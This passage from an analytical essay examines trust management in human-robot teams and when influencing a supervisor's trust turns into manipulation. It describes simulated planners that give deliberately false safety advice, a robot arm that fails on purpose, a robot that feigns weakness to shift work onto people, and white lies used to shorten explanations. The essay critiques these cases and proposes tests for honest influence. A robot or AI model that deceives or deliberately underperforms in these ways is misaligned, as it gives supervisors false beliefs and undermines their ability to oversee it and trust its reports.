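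"Best" here means best given the person's responses. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. If a supervisor underestimates the robot, she keeps refusing permission, and the robot learns to leave the work to her. If she overestimates it, she approves actions she should refuse, and the robot learns to expect her approval. The method can therefore adapt very well to badly calibrated trust. Basich and colleagues suggest an initial training phase and standard criteria for approval, which should help. A robot could also show its estimate of success when it asks for permission, so that the supervisor's answer depends less on her general impression of it.

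### When a task needs more trust than the robot merits

The biggest danger in trust satisficing is that a team may raise trust to the required level when the robot isn't reliable enough to justify it. The search drone succeeds 85% of the time, which justifies enough trust for the empty warehouse (58% required) but not for an unsupervised search near civilians (95% required). The right response depends on what the drone's supervisor believes.

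| Her estimate of the drone | Required success rate | What she does | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 58% | Delegates | None needed for this task |
| 50% | 58% | Searches by hand | Show her evidence that the drone does better |
| 85% | 95% | Searches by hand | Supervise the drone, improve it, or keep searching by hand |
| 97% | 95% | Delegates | Warn her, and supervise the drone or search by hand |

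The supervisor in the third row has perfectly calibrated trust, but it falls 10 percentage points short of the requirement. If a confident message raised her estimate to 96%, her trust would be sufficient by the framework's standard and she would delegate the search. She would then be misusing the drone, because a delegated search would score an average of 8.5 − 13.5 = −5 points, compared with 5 for searching by hand.

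If she supervised the drone and caught 90% of its failures, the average score would be 5.9 points, slightly better than searching by hand. If engineers could raise the drone's success rate to 97%, perhaps by making it fly more slowly, it could search alone and average 7 points. Either change would make delegation sensible without misleading her.

Parts of Webb and Hunt's framework encourage the wrong response. They suggest choosing trust-satisficing actions by how effective each has been in experiments, but experiments on repair mostly measure how much trust rises. After the mission, the team asks whether its actions brought trust up to a sufficient level or reduced the requirement, so a misleading promise that raised trust to 96% would count as a success.

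Webb and Hunt have a good reply. They include dampening trust in robots whose capabilities no longer suit the task, and they call for training that gives people accurate expectations. When a task requires more trust than a robot can or should have, they recommend more human control. On this reading, satisficing is a useful addition to calibration because it saves effort by leaving harmless errors alone, as in the first row of the table, and treats the trust a task requires as something the team can change. With calibration alone, the supervisor in the third row would know not to delegate an unsupervised search, but not how to make the drone useful.

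The reply works if the framework also explicitly forbids raising a person's trust above what the robot merits for the task. The team would then compare the requirement with the robot's estimated success rate before considering the supervisor's trust. If the robot falls short, the team improves it, adds supervision or gives the task to someone else. The limit depends on the robot's estimate of its own competence, which can be wrong, so the margin should be wide when that estimate is unreliable.

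Leaving harmless errors in trust uncorrected also becomes risky when the reliability a task requires can rise quickly. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the drone succeeds 97% of the time still makes the right decision in the empty warehouse. If civilians then come in, she has to correct that belief while the drone is already flying towards them. The team could warn her before the search starts, or require in its concept of operations that the drone stop when it detects a person and hover until she takes control.

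## When managing trust becomes manipulation

The main ethical objection to trust management is that it may lead a robot to manipulate its supervisor, which here means steering her decisions by giving her a false belief or exploiting a weakness in her judgement. The objection assumes that a soft assurance is anything about the robot that changes trust, whether or not it is true, and that a robot planning for the best team performance will choose whatever moves trust in a useful direction. If both assumptions hold, the robot may deceive its supervisor, because a false signal will sometimes be more useful than a true one.

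The first premise is true by definition, though Israelsen and Ahmed add the aim that people should use the robot appropriately. This aim rules out false reports that lead to misuse, but not those that lead to good decisions. For example, if a supervisor habitually discounts the convoy vehicle's reports, an exaggerated figure might lead her to the right choice.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how engineers build the planner. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) points out that lying and cooperation both rely on modelling what someone else believes. A planner that predicts a person's reactions can therefore choose a lie for its effect, but whether it does depends on its reward, its assumptions about people and the actions available to it.

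### How a planner came to give false advice

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is heavy and takes time to put on. When she goes in, she finds out whether there was a threat. Her trust rises if the recommendation matched what she found and falls if it didn't. With the researchers' weights for injury and lost time, each site loses the team this many points:

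| | Gear | No gear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Gear is therefore the better choice when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

Trust follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. The person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her trust, $t$. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does the rest of the time. In the disuse model, she ignores the robot and decides using a danger estimate she received before the mission. In the reverse-psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

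Suppose the robot puts the chance of a threat at 90% and a human teammate's trust in it is one third. The average loss is 60 points if she wears protective gear and 100 if she doesn't. The reverse-psychology model assumes she follows the robot's recommendation a third of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The average loss is therefore 86 points if the robot recommends gear and 73 if it recommends no gear. A planner that considers only the task would advise her to go without gear, even though the site is probably dangerous.

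The false advice also makes the next false recommendation more effective. She will probably meet a threat and conclude that the robot was wrong. With counts of 50 good experiences and 100 bad ones, her trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29, so she is more likely to do the opposite of the next recommendation. Guo and colleagues found this feedback loop in the planner's policy, which assigned low trust roughly the same value as high trust. Because failures change trust more than successes do, the planner gave false advice even when trust was slightly above 0.5.

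Under the reverse-psychology model, recommending gear instead of no gear changes the chance that she wears it by

$$t-(1-t)=2t-1,$$

which is negative when trust is below 0.5, so the advice works backwards. Under the disuse model, the change is simply $t$. Honest advice can then be ineffective but never counterproductive, and Guo and colleagues' planner did not manipulate the person.

### Changing the model or the reward

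Switching to the disuse model prevents the manipulation only if the robot has better information than the person. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's danger estimate as the accurate one, it assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, because the team did better when she ignored the robot. In this simulation, the robot could lose trust only by being wrong, so the planner again had an incentive to give bad advice. An honest robot would tell her that her information was better, but this one could only recommend gear or no gear.

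Guo and colleagues' other remedy kept the reverse-psychology model but gave the planner a bonus whenever its recommendation matched what the person found. The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth and last. The planner then gave honest advice in most situations early in the mission, even if trust started slightly below 0.5. At the last site, where there was no later trust to gain, it still gave false advice to a distrustful person.

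The "trust-seeking" reward gives the robot a bonus whenever trust rises. In the paper's model, only correct recommendations raise trust, so the bonus rewards accuracy. If a robot could also gain trust by apologizing or exaggerating, the same bonus would reward those too.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of planner and person. These are the average losses with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33:

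| Planner | Loss if people do the opposite | Loss if people ignore the robot | Final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes reverse psychology, no bonus | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
| Assumes reverse psychology, with bonus | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes disuse, no bonus | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |

The manipulative planner in the first row saves 110 points compared with the honest one in the last row if distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises, but loses 98 more if they ignore it. A designer who prefers the manipulative planner for its score would need to believe that at least 47% of distrustful people do the opposite. The evidence Guo and colleagues cite for this reaction comes from people dealing with other people, and their simulations had no human participants. The result shows that rewarding a robot for team performance can lead it to deceive people, but not that deceiving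 real searchers would help them.

### Failing on purpose

The table-clearing arm studied by Chen and colleagues is a harder case, because its deception was meant to prevent a mistake. The arm deliberately failed with the bottles so that an overly trusting person would take the wine glass herself. It did this in simulations where it had a 90% chance of failing with the glass and clearing a bottle was worth only 0.3 points.

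If she leaves the glass to the arm, the average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, compared with 0 if she takes it herself. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that she leaves the glass to the arm by more than about 12 percentage points. Deception was the best plan partly because the planner had no honest alternative. A spoken warning could have the same effect without losing any points, but the arm could not speak, as Chen and colleagues note.

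The deliberate failures make the person's trust better suited to how well the arm handles the glass, but they do so by giving her a false belief about how well it handles bottles. If she later has a crate of bottles to move, she may carry them herself even though the arm could have done it.

Deliberate failures can also hide real faults. In the earlier motor example, a single failure raised the supervisor's estimate of the chance of a bad motor from 10% to 25%. Suppose she knows that the drone also fails on purpose in 30% of the tasks it would otherwise complete. The same failure now raises her estimate to only 15%, so she is slower to ground a faulty drone. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect deliberate deception, but that assumption would be hard to maintain once such robots were common.

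In the simulations, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximized trust, but the simulations did not include a planner that could give a warning. Maximizing trust didn't make the robot more open about its weakness either. The trust-maximizing planner reached for the glass first, partly because the person was most likely to step in at that point and so would not see the arm fail.

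*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies robots whose goals differ from the person's. In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round and would rather the other did the carrying. If the person knew how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot would bring all four plates. Because she doesn't know, it brings one and stops. She infers that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself. She estimates the robot's effort at 0.67, when it is really 0.2. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, hers falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates.

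Even a fully rational person who knew that the robot might be acting to influence her was misled if she began with little idea of the cost. She avoided this only if she was already confident that the cost was low.

Losey and Sadigh think a robot that pretends to be weak could be useful when people depend too much on its assistance. In their user study, robots that modeled people as trusting led participants to become more involved. A patient recovering from a stroke might benefit from doing more herself, but she may still object to the pretence.

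### Is influence acceptable if it makes trust more accurate?

A strict response to these cases is to work only on making the robot trustworthy, without trying to influence people's trust. That would remove the planner's incentive to deceive, but the robot's tyres and movements would still affect how much people trust it. People may also benefit less from a better robot if they start with low trust. In Guo and colleagues' simulations with the disuse model, making the robot much more accurate saved 23 points when trust started at 0.67 and only 16 when it started at 0.33.

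A more permissive view allows any influence that moves trust towards the robot's actual competence. Webb and Hunt come close to this view when they refer to "trust manipulation strategies", but their example of lowering trust is a timely warning about the robot's limitations, which is ordinary information. The permissive view is wrong because, as with the arm that fails on purpose, a person's overall trust can become better calibrated while one of her beliefs becomes less accurate. The standard should therefore apply to each belief that a signal is likely to affect.

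White lies raise the same problem. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue team in which a person asks a robot to explain a plan over a limited communication link. The robot could explain it quickly by telling her, falsely, that a door is blocked. The explanation algorithm normally changes the person's understanding of the task only to bring it closer to the robot's own model, so it can produce the lie only if designers relax that constraint. The lie is harmless if she never needs the door, but it could trap her if fire cuts off the other exit.

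A constraint that removes known falsehoods from the planner's options is more dependable than a trust bonus, which only makes them less rewarding. The constraint doesn't prevent misleading omissions, however. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that a minimal explanation can be a lie by omission if it relies on the listener's false beliefs to stay short.

### Would disclosure be enough?

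Another position is that people should know when and how a robot is influencing them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which examines informed consent to social robots, uses the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of deception. In superficial state deception, a robot gives a false impression of its capabilities. In hidden state deception, which Danaher considers more serious, it withholds something about itself in a way that betrays people's expectations. For example, a robot that conceals its dangers denies people the information they need to consent to interacting with it.

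Sometimes disclosure is easy, requiring only one sentence at the start of a call. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a 2018 demonstration of Google Duplex, a telephone system that booked a reservation without disclosing that it was a machine. It used pauses and "um" so naturally that the person who answered did not realize what she was talking to.

A human-robot team could put its disclosure in the concept of operations that Webb and Hunt recommend, which sets out what the robots communicate. It might state that the vehicle shows extra warnings to supervisors who rarely override it. But a general notice does not make false reports acceptable, because a supervisor who knows that some recommendations are false still can't tell which ones, and bystanders under a drone's flight path will not have read the notice.

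Some deception needs no notice because it is part of a game. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) studies a robot that deceives people playfully, like ice-cream sellers who keep snatching the cone away. Customers usually recognize the joke and get their ice cream. This exception does not cover a robot that deceives someone deciding whether to put on protective gear, because that person has not agreed to a game.

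### Can people trust a machine at all?

*Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (2021) examines some philosophers' claim that people should not trust robots. A common argument for this claim is that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill or sense of obligation, which is why they can betray you. A machine has neither, so on this view people can rely on it and be disappointed by it, but trust would be misplaced.

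Israelsen and Ahmed answer that many experiments have found that people develop trust in machines, but this doesn't show that they should. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* instead suggests asking how much people should trust a robot, since people naturally form trusting relationships with things they deal with repeatedly.

Trust here means willingness to depend on the robot, so people can clearly trust machines, and can do so well or badly. The philosophical objection still matters because friendly eyes and apologies create a risk that people will count on goodwill the robot does not have. It also helps to show that the engineers who chose the convoy vehicle's reward and the organization that deployed it are responsible if it deceives its supervisor, since they can betray the supervisor even if the vehicle can't.

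### Telling information from manipulation

Designers could ask these questions about any soft assurance:

1. Does it make each belief it is likely to affect more accurate?
2. Given the same evidence about the task, would the robot make the same claim if the person's trust, or the decision the planner favoured, were different?
3. Would it still work if the person knew how the robot chose it?

The reverse-psychology advice fails all of them. It misrepresents the danger, it changes with her trust even when the danger estimate stays the same, and it would stop working if she understood it. The arm's deliberate failures also give a false impression and depend on her trust. Explaining the reason for them would tell her that the arm would probably drop the glass, which would make the failures unnecessary.

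A robot can still adapt to its user under the second question. It may show a true warning only to people who are likely to overlook the danger, as long as it never tells the others that there is no danger.

People could still tell where the drone is heading from its imitation eyes after learning how they work. Israelsen and Ahmed count the eyes as useful even if they see nothing. Designers can ask bystanders what they think the drone has seen, to find out whether they wrongly believe it has noticed them. If many are mistaken, turn signals would be better, since they show direction without suggesting sight. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) proposes grading this kind of deception by level, which suits the eyes better than simply calling them honest or dishonest.

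**An apology when the fault remains.** *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a robot cannot at present mean what it says. A drone's "I'm sorry" is therefore insincere, though this does little harm to a supervisor who knows it. The more serious problem is that the apology may imply that the failure is now less likely, which is false if the motor is still failing. The drone could instead say "My motor is failing and this may happen again", which would pass all three tests.

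**A true report can be framed to get approval.** The convoy vehicle could truthfully report either that it escapes on nine missions out of ten or that it is captured on one in ten. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that people can react differently to the same choice depending on how it is presented. If the vehicle uses the first wording when its planner recommends going and the second when it recommends waiting, it fails the second test without making a false statement. Selecting which results to show can fail the same test. The small aircraft in the earlier wind simulation could report "very good" for reaching one target and leave out "very bad" for its battery. A fixed format that always gives both figures would prevent this.

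The tests don't settle which fixed format is fairest, because every display has to put something first. They also don't settle cases where the person has asked for the influence. Before a long mission, a supervisor who knows she gets careless when tired might ask the vehicle to describe risks more vividly late at night. The vehicle would then exploit a bias in her judgement, but by a method she chose and understands.

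The hardest case is a lie in an emergency. Suppose a guide robot has two seconds to turn a crowd away from a slow exit, and "that exit is blocked" works better than the truth. The tests correctly classify this as manipulation, but they cannot determine whether it is wrong if it saves lives, or how many people will ignore the next robot that says an exit is blocked. A fire service that wants to allow such lies should make that decision in advance and take public responsibility for it, instead of leaving the choice to a planner whose objective covers only the people in the building that day.
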